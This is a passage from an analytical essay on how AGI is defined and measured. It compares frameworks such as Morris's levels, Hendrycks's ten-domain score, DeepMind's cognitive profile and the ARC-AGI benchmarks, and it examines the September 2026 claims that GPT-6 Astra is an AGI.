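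*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the 2023 grid because it classes every system as either narrow or general. The objection is fair, because the difference between a system that handles a third of office tasks and one that handles two thirds is large and easy to describe, but the grid has no intermediate levels to record it.

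*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates the grid highly for treating generality explicitly but finds the link between percentiles and levels underspecified. It also notes that there is no set procedure for revising the levels, and that choosing benchmarks and certifying systems remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scheme, Google DeepMind, which would in effect be assessing its own models.

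#### Autonomy on a separate scale

Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of the grid because they think it depends on how people use a system. They rate it on a separate scale, which also starts with "No AI" at level 0. At level 1 the AI is a tool, like an app that translates a street sign. At level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked, such as summarising documents. It is an equal collaborator at level 3, an expert that leads while a person guides it at level 4, and an agent that acts alone at level 5.

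Better systems "unlock" higher levels of autonomy, but people can still choose a lower one. For example, even when cars can drive themselves, a driving examiner will want the candidate to drive. By contrast, OpenAI's charter includes autonomy, meaning working unsupervised, in its definition of AGI. A system that could do every intellectual task, but only as a consultant, could therefore be an AGI on the grid but not under the charter.

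Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to require at least a Virtuoso AGI. That now looks too cautious as a forecast of what people would do, since developers let coding agents work alone on long tasks well before anyone had shown that a system had reached that level.

### "A Definition of AGI"

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about language models, are among its 33 authors. The standard is one person's abilities, not the combined expertise of every profession, so it requires much less breadth than Competent AGI. It leaves out physical skills, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't offer it as a predictor of automation.

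"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which it calls the best-supported model of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory by giving many people many different tests and using factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. For instance, people who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, so the two tests probably draw on the same ability. The resulting hierarchy has dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, a smaller number of broad abilities above them, and general intelligence at the top. Most major individual IQ tests now follow the theory.

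Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score. They count a system that scores 100% as an AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
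| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Work out which flat shape folds into a cube | 0% | 4% |
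| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out text against the clock | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are now out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' official page for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. When Adam Khoja, one of the 33, reposted an essay about the definition, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in his forecast of a 50% chance of a score of 95% or more by the end of 2028. He did not include a new score.

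Anyone could score a model, because the definition describes tasks and doesn't set fixed questions. Evaluators can use the best tests available at the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions in case a company has trained its model on them. As a result, two evaluators may give the same model different scores.

#### The jagged profile

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged", meaning that some abilities are very strong and others very weak, while a typical person's abilities are more even.

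Job interviews depend on people's abilities not being jagged. If a candidate can explain a difficult piece of calculus, the employer can safely assume, without testing it, that she will remember tomorrow what he told her today. He would need to test a machine's memory separately. An impressive result in one domain is much weaker evidence about other domains for a machine than for a person, which is a good argument for testing every domain.

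Developers can partly cover these gaps by using one ability in place of another, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". A model that can't store memories can reread a long record of past conversations each time, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. The researchers regard this as a brittle illusion of generality, since rereading takes a lot of computation and stops working once a project has run for weeks.

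They may be right about the cost, but if a workaround worked, it would be no more of an illusion than Otto's notebook, which does get him to the museum. Their better objection is that rereading fails when the record gets too long, and an evaluator can find that limit by experiment.

### Can a good average hide a disabling gap?

Hendrycks and colleagues give the domains equal weight to reward breadth, and acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable. The choice noticeably affects the score, even between weightings that aren't obviously wrong. GPT-5 would score 63% (57 points out of 90) if long-term memory storage were left out, and 51% if memory storage counted for 20% and the weights of the other nine domains were reduced equally to make room.

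The larger issue is whether to add the scores at all. Addition lets a strength make up for a weakness, so a system with nothing in one domain and full marks in the rest gets 90%. A geometric mean does not allow this. It multiplies the ten scores, each as a percentage of the marks available in its domain, and takes the tenth root:

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)

GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because one of the scores multiplied together is zero. GPT-4's is also zero, so the mean does not show any of the progress between the two models.

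Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, because the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Fourati averages the results over every p from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (He used an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5.)

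The measure heavily penalises a gap in a single domain. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would score about 36%.

Fourati replaces each zero with one in a million to avoid multiplying by zero. He therefore reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although the true value is 0. The 16% is an artefact of the number he chose, since one in a trillion would have given about 4%. His overall figure is less sensitive to the zero and would drop only to about 22% if it were left in.

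The same sensitivity makes the geometric mean a poor measure of progress. If GPT-5 had scored 1% of the marks for memory storage, its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to 39%. The result depends heavily on the difference between no ability and very little, which the published scores can't show because they come in whole points, ten to a domain.

Fourati compares his figures with results on two other benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of hard visual puzzles. Those scores are closer to his 24% for the model than to 58%. GPT-4 scored roughly 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, which is close to his 7%. These comparisons are weak support because the percentage of questions a model gets right depends on how hard the designers made them, so there is no reason for it to equal a percentage of general intelligence.

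Hendrycks and colleagues had largely conceded the main point in their own paper. They write that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would suffer from "amnesia", that the total "could be misleading", and that evaluators should report the whole profile. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) says that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link, which is hard to reconcile with adding up its scores.

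The choice of average doesn't affect whether a system counts as an AGI, because AGI means a score of 100%, and each of these averages reaches 100% only when every domain does. An average below 100% can hide a gap in a domain. Under Khoja's threshold of 95%, for example, a system with half marks for memory storage and full marks elsewhere would qualify.

People disagree about how serious the gap in memory is. *Continual Learning*, a response to the definition, argues that the zero makes AGI's arrival impossible to predict, because there is no measurable progress to extrapolate. Khoja and Hiscott also consider memory the most uncertain of the remaining problems, but they expect one breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models to be enough to solve it. They think ordinary engineering could close the other gaps.

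### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, criticize earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for not covering all of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with people. The lack of comparisons is strange because Hendrycks and colleagues' definition refers to a well-educated adult. They specified what such an adult should be able to do, but did not base their scores on testing a sample of adults on the whole set of tasks.

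The framework, which Morris and Shane Legg also worked on, has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the marks, but Burnell and colleagues leave it out of the faculties and would measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and the network.

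They propose three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no model has trained on them, and an independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of adults, with the same instructions, the same way of answering and the same tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have finished upper secondary school, or high school in America.
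3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms, and plot the ten percentages as a profile.

The scores for the ten faculties are not combined into a total, so nobody has to choose how to average them. A system below the human median in some faculty would probably struggle with some real work. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample at almost anything tested, though Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

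So far this is mostly a plan. The profiles they published describe hypothetical systems, and they found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a public competition to design tests for five of the abilities.

### Which people?

The four definitions use different standards: humans in general, adults with the relevant skill, a well-educated adult, and a sample of people who finished secondary school. A system's result can depend almost entirely on which standard is used. Few people who left school at eighteen can read a chest X-ray, so a program that was right slightly more often than chance might beat the median of Burnell's sample, but it would rank near the bottom among radiologists.

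Burnell and colleagues chose their sample because real work calls for knowledge that people usually develop through education. The sample is a reasonable comparison for faculties like attention and memory, which nearly everyone uses. For specialist knowledge, Morris's comparison with skilled adults is a better guide to whether a machine could do the job.

A profile also describes no actual person. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but not of whole people. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be below the median in all ten, so nearly everyone might beat the system in at least one. Human abilities tend to go together, which makes the true number much larger, but it would still be less than half. For the same reason, most people are not above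 the median in everything, so requiring this of an AGI means requiring it to be better than a typical person.

A perfect score under the 2025 definition is even further from what a typical person could achieve. Someone blind from birth would lose ten points for visual processing and four for visual working memory, and so could score at most 86%. Henry Molaison would have lost most of the points for memory storage. Sighted adults with good memories would also lose points, since the example questions cover the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto, a pose in classical sculpture. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100% describes a "highly proficient" individual, not just anyone with a degree. A perfect score is a sensible sufficient condition for AGI, because a machine that achieved it would surely have general intellectual ability, but requiring one would exclude nearly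 all humans, who are the only general intelligences we know.

### Does a human test measure the same thing in a machine?

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used reasoning test, candidates work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and pick the missing one. Most people can see the shapes clearly, so differences in their scores come mainly from reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images, and that with text they beat most humans. The image version was therefore largely a test of those models' vision.

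Spelling is another example. GPT-4 got no marks on questions about letters and words, such as which letter is missing from "do_r". A child who failed these would probably be unable to read. GPT-4 could read well enough to summarise a contract, but it received text in chunks of several letters rather than one letter at a time.

Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychological tests might not be valid for machines and should be checked first. The factor analysis behind Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory doesn't provide that check, because it only shows which abilities go together in people. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that finds correlations among the abilities of AI systems too, but that doesn't show that those abilities fall into the same ten groups.

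One remedy is to present the same problem in several forms, as Burnell and colleagues recommend. If a model solves a puzzle in words but fails it in pictures, the failure is evidence about its vision, and the evaluator should not lower its score for reasoning.

Tools cause a similar problem. A question about a historical date tests the memory of a person without a phone, but a system with internet access only has to search for the answer. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. They argue that developers often don't disclose the parts, and that the model alone may behave quite differently from the product people use. They acknowledge the drawback that the same model would then count as more or less intelligent when its harness changes, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up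 a calculator.

The effect can be very large. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. A person taking the test keeps her train of thought between moves, so the second result seems the fairer comparison, though the first is useful to anyone whose software discards the reasoning.

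Burnell and colleagues would at least give the human participants the same tools as the machine. Morris and colleagues would choose the tools according to the purpose of the comparison. They suggest testing whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a person driving a modern car that has driver-assistance technology, because that is what it would replace. By the same reasoning, an AI accountant should be compared with an accountant who has a spreadsheet, and perhaps with one who has an AI.

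## Should a definition be fixed before progress is measured?

The main argument for agreeing on a definition of AGI before measuring progress is that nobody can check whether a test measures AGI without one. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) cites the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 remark that intelligence is "what the tests test". If AGI were likewise whatever the current benchmarks test, those benchmarks would be valid by definition.

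A fixed definition also stops people from changing the standard after they see the result. Researchers who run a drug trial normally register in advance what will count as success. Otherwise, a company whose drug failed to prevent heart attacks could claim success because patients slept better. Without a fixed definition, an AI company with forty benchmark scores can similarly pick the most flattering, and a sceptic can decide that a test was too easy after a model has passed it.

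### Do AI benchmarks measure the right things?

Many benchmark designers don't say what they want to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models. About 78% of these papers defined the ability or property they measured, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, 32% included a comparison with people, and 16% used statistics to check whether differences between models might be due to chance.

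Benchmark designers often chose questions for convenience. One popular source is AIME, an American school mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is a poor guide to how the model handles numbers that are harder to work with. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

These percentages are approximate because they depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But even on a generous reading, a large share of benchmarks have no stated reason to believe that they measure what their names suggest.

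Researchers can also look for the problem in the scores themselves. Two bathroom scales should agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a tape measure, although heavy people tend to be tall. Psychologists call close agreement between measures of the same thing convergent validity, and the lack of such agreement between measures of different things discriminant validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this check to AI by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing how each benchmark ranked the models.

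Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did.

One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is meant to detect social bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that one can't tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ's accuracy score resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. Companies that report this score as their only evidence about bias may therefore be reporting on reasoning instead.

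As Desai and colleagues acknowledge, reasoning and knowledge scores could overlap even if each test is sound. If one general ability drives most scores, all the rankings will look alike. Either way, a definition that scores reasoning and knowledge separately, as Hendrycks and colleagues' does, draws a distinction that these benchmarks do not confirm in machines.

### Carnap's four requirements

Fixing a definition early is only useful if it is a good one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described in 1950 how scientists replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one, a process he called explication. His example was "fish", which once covered whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that leaves whales out, because the animals that remain have much more in common. Carnap set four requirements for the new concept:

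- It should be similar enough to ordinary usage that people are still talking about roughly the same thing.
- It should be exact, with clear rules for applying it.
- It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that one can state many general laws with it.
- It should be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Pei Wang applies these requirements to definitions of AI. For him, an exact definition draws a clear boundary around the field, and a fruitful one guides research. He objects to defining AI by the hard problems it can solve, because each problem may get its own special solution, leaving the field without a common subject. He uses the requirements to argue for his own definition, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources.

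OpenAI's charter definition is simple, since it takes one clause. It is also fairly close to what many people mean by AGI, though it leaves out unpaid work. It is inexact because "most" is ambiguous. As for fruitfulness, an economist could connect it with wages and employment, but it gives an engineer little idea of what to work on next.

Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain definition has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It is much more exact, but it is complicated, and its pass mark of 100% departs from ordinary usage by excluding almost every human. It has been fruitful in Wang's sense, since it drew attention to models' inability to store new memories, but not yet in Carnap's sense, because nobody has found laws that connect the total score with anything else.

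Carnap considered simplicity the least important of the four requirements, so he would probably have preferred the ten domains for measuring progress. Someone choosing a definition for a newspaper article could reasonably prefer the charter's. The requirements help identify the trade-offs in each definition, but they do not determine which one is correct.

### What happened to the Turing test

Turing's test is the oldest criterion for machine intelligence that people still use. As Efimov explains in *Post-turing Methodology*, Turing proposed it in 1950 instead of trying to define machine intelligence. He predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a machine from a person after five minutes of questions. People later treated this forecast as the pass mark for the test.

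In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced more than 30% of the judges in a contest at the Royal Society in London that it was human. It posed as a thirteen-year-old boy from Odessa, which excused its bad English and limited knowledge. Gary Marcus said the result merely revealed "the ease with which we can fool others", and few researchers disagreed.

The study by Jones and Bergen was much more careful. In the version they released in 2025, judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real human 73% of the time when it was told to play a shy young person who used internet slang. Without that instruction, the figure fell to 36%. For ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, it was 23%.

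The Turing test was 75 years old, and nobody had adjusted it to suit the machine that had now passed it in a controlled experiment. Hardly anyone concluded that AGI had arrived. AI researchers had a good reason to change the standard in this case, though cynics say they always do. They had learned since the test was proposed that passing for a person is easier than doing what a person can do. ELIZA's 23% suggests how little it takes to fool people, and the large effect of a few lines about slang shows that the test partly measures acting.

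The Turing test weakens the case for fixing a standard early. It was firmly fixed, but people later ignored it because they no longer thought it was the right standard. Efimov adds that a bad standard does harm while it lasts, because engineers build systems to meet it. For example, the design of a chatbot that is very good at deceiving judges is no use for driving a car.

### The ARC-AGI benchmarks

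François Chollet defined intelligence as efficient learning, then released ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to measure it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language and only basic knowledge of objects, shapes and counting. Each has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help.

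The benchmark remained difficult for AI for five years. Chollet's figures, reproduced by Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, show the best general language models rising from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, one of the first reasoning models, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power.

ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that Chollet co-founded to run the benchmarks, introduced ARC-AGI-2 three months later. Its puzzles combine several rules, and ARC Prize estimated that a version of o3 would score about 4%. At least two people had solved each puzzle, though the average participant scored only 60%. By December 2026, this version was also no longer a useful test. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of that year's competition scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles, compared with 24% for the previous year's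 winner.

Some of the improvement may have come from practice. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. While solving a puzzle given only as numbers, Google's Gemini 3 referred to green and magenta, the colours used for those numbers in ARC-AGI, though nobody had mentioned colours or the benchmark's name. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC-AGI material. A high score then reflects both skill at one type of puzzle and the ability to learn new ones, which Chollet had set out to keep separate.

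ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games that have no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has a few possible moves, and must discover how the game works and what counts as winning. The score depends on how few moves the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave the best AI score as 0.26%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% less than six months later.

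#### Did ARC Prize move the goalposts?

ARC Prize describes its target, the remaining gap between AI and human-level AGI, as "definitionally a moving target", but it can replace a test without changing its definition of AGI. A school does the same with algebra when it sets a new exam every year because pupils have seen the old one. ARC Prize has kept to the idea that an AGI could acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and each benchmark tests a small part of that ability.

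ARC Prize also announced in advance that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system was an AGI. It held to this when Astra came close to a perfect score, writing in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games in the benchmark have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

Another of ARC Prize's formulations is harder to defend. In 2025 it wrote that we will have achieved AGI when we can find no more tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. This depends on how persistently and imaginatively designers search for such tasks, so they could declare AGI too soon or never declare it. By Carnap's standards, the definition is simple and has been very fruitful, since it has led to three good benchmarks, but it is not exact.

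The tests also produced a result that ARC Prize had not predicted from its definition. Its staff had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, which would solve the games only after far more exploration. Instead, when its reasoning was kept between requests, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

#### Which system got the score?

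Astra's two scores came from the same network run in two different harnesses. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model write notes and carry them forward but discards its private reasoning after each move. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, keeps that reasoning and condenses the older parts of a long session. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

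| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous scores come from different rows, so comparing them slightly understates the effect of the harness. Changing the harness moved the score by 45 points at the "high" setting and about 80 at "low". With the adapter, the amount of reasoning had almost no effect. With the standard harness, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none, perhaps because private reasoning doesn't help if it is lost before the next move.

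OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with the settings OpenAI uses in its own products. In the official harness, the model had to work out the game afresh before every move. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

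However, using the same harness for every company affects how their models compare. Faisal reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, led Google's Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points with the standard harness but by only 2.5 with adapters. It is a mistake to compare one model's adapter score with another's standard score, such as Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol got on the official leaderboard.

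As a candidate for AGI, "Astra" could mean the network alone or the network with a particular harness, and the scores show that one may pass where the other fails. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. That is demanding, and nobody tested how people would do if they lost their train of thought every few seconds and had only their notes. It would be fairer to judge whole systems, as Burnell and colleagues propose, and to publish the harness with the score.

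ARC Prize's statement that "humans score 100%" means that people have solved every game, not that a typical person gets full marks. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra got 62.7% on different games, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but even Astra's lower score may be above an ordinary person's.

### The case for measuring first

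People made thermometers for more than two centuries before they had a good definition of temperature. In 1848, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale that did not depend on mercury, alcohol or any other particular substance. Physicists could not have waited for his definition, because he based it on a theory of heat engines that relied on thermometer measurements.

Early thermometer makers had a problem much like that of benchmark designers. They couldn't check that mercury expands evenly as it warms without a thermometer already known to be right. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault instead compared thermometers of the same type to see which type agreed best. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when he varied the amount of air in them. He therefore trusted air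 thermometers without first settling what temperature was.

Desai and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks is close to Regnault's method of comparing thermometers, and it shows that researchers can learn a good deal about tests without an agreed definition of intelligence. But its results are less encouraging than his. The reasoning benchmarks agree with one another, but they agree just as well with benchmarks meant to measure other things, so their agreement is not good evidence that they measure reasoning in particular.

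Measuring temperature differs from measuring progress toward AGI in two other ways. Developers train their models with the benchmarks in mind, which has no equivalent in measuring the temperature of water. The early thermometer makers also had a rough definition to start from, since anybody could feel that boiling water was hotter than ice. The history of temperature is therefore a good argument against insisting on a *precise* definition at the start, but not an argument for starting with none. Carnap himself used temperature as an example of an exact concept that grew out of a vague one.

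Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, has argued that a vague goal can still give clear direction from far away, and that people begin to dispute it only as they get close. Someone driving from Edinburgh to London can go south for hours without knowing where London officially begins. The boundary matters only near the city, when passengers may disagree about whether they have arrived. On this view, the disputes about AGI are a sign that AI has come close to it, and researchers in 2005 lost nothing by being vague.

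This is mostly right about the distant past, when almost any increase in breadth was progress by everybody's definition, but it is less true of the years from 2020 to 2024. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4o was enormous by the standard of useful work but almost nothing by Chollet's, a rise from 0% to 5%. AGI was still a long way off by both definitions, but people who accepted the useful-work definition had reason to keep building larger models, while those who accepted Chollet's had reason to look for a new method.

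A vague definition can be enough to judge whether systems are getting closer to AGI, but not whether one has reached it. Astra is ahead of GPT-4 on practically every test, so one can say it is closer to AGI without choosing a threshold. Saying that it has reached AGI requires a threshold, and the claim is more convincing if that threshold was set beforehand.

### Should AGI be the goal at all?

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart think that both sides treat a political question as a technical one. They argue that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like health or cruelty. Calling behaviour intelligent is partly approving of it, so whoever defines intelligence has to decide which behaviour is worth having. Whoever defines AGI has to make the same decision, and also decide which machines are worth building.

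Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find value judgements even in definitions that look neutral. OpenAI's charter treats paid work as the work that counts. Morris and colleagues set out only to provide a common language for comparing systems, but they leave out physical tasks, which are no harder to test than mental ones. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard this as ranking the mental above the physical. They object that companies and researchers make value judgements without saying so and that the people the technology will affect have no part in them, but they do not consider the judgements themselves a flaw.

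In 2025 Blili-Hamelin and a larger group went further by urging researchers to stop treating AGI as the "north-star goal" of their field. They argued that the word creates an illusion of agreement among people who want different things, and that vague goals encourage bad science because no experiment can count against them. A promise of generality also lets developers put off deciding what a system is for and how to test it. They recommended specific and more varied goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

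No definition of AGI is free of values, but this does not make measurement arbitrary. The concept of health also involves values, and doctors still measure blood pressure. Once someone has decided that a task matters, whether a machine can do it is a matter of fact. People who disagree about whether physical work should count can still agree that a particular robot cannot change a bed.

Some good evidence supports the advice to choose specific goals. AlphaFold came from a specific goal with a clear test, and biologists use it every day. But general systems have also solved specific problems that their developers did not build them to solve. In that respect, aiming at breadth has not been bad science, whatever one thinks of the term "AGI".

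Whether AGI needs a definition also doesn't depend on whether it is a good goal. Someone who wants governments to forbid AGI has to say what they should forbid, just as a company that wants to build it has to say what it is building. If every definition contains a choice of values, that is a reason to publish the choice before the results, so people can argue about it without knowing whose product will benefit.

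## Has AGI already been built?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived".

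### The claims of September 2026

Neither man named a definition, and journalists attributed different ones to Brockman. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, tied Brockman's claim to the OpenAI charter's "most economically valuable work". The Next Web reported in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) that Brockman had used OpenAI's other wording, systems generally smarter than humans.

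In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman called AGI "almost this blurry thing". He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but it hadn't happened that way. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. This is largely a forecast of what people will say, and it could come true without anyone showing that a model meets a particular definition.

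Huang was blunter but less consistent. He had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). He then told investors on an earnings call that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Most people would call an AI "narrow" if it is good only at certain tasks.

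Huang also had money at stake. Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, The Next Web notes, and he promised in his post that 400,000 more Nvidia chips would come online next. Fortune (2026) reported that Gary Marcus asked whether this gave Huang a financial incentive to declare AGI. It did, which is a reason to check the claim but not to think it false. Marcus's other complaint, that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", is more serious.

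Two Australian researchers gave their reactions in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh was confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson did not believe that Astra was AGI, arguing that no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her reason supports withholding judgement, because without a stable definition one can't say that Astra falls short either.

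The consultancy Forrester did have a definition, published in August 2025. It applied this definition to Astra in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* and concluded that Astra had reached the first of four stages of AGI. Forrester credited Astra with learning within a single session and with building its own tools, because it wrote new software libraries while playing unfamiliar games. Forrester deserves credit for writing its criteria down in advance, but a system can reach the first stage by working well "within a specific domain" under close supervision, which a narrow system could do. Forrester's definition of AGI requires autonomous action across domains, so even by that definition a system at the first stage need not be an AGI.

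### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which links researchers who work on general intelligence, compared Astra with the tests people had proposed over the years. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. It scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, another test of AI agents.

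Most people would score close to zero on FrontierMath Tier 4, so Astra's lower score on AutomationBench doesn't show that it is worse than people at that kind of work.

Astra had no results on many of the proposed tests. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society had only evidence from earlier GPT models. A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it produces something its designers can't explain from its design. This was demanding for programs made of explicit rules, but it is a poor test of learned models because their developers can't fully explain even a routine email. Wozniak's coffee test, also on the society's list, requires a robot, so a model released as software could not take it as written.

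The society warns against adding up what different systems can do. A more capable internal model found the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI disclosed within days of the two claims, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. Astra also can't drive, as Waymo's cars can. Someone who counts a group of cooperating agents as one system might credit the group with all these abilities, but Brockman and Huang were talking about a single model.

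### The argument from breadth

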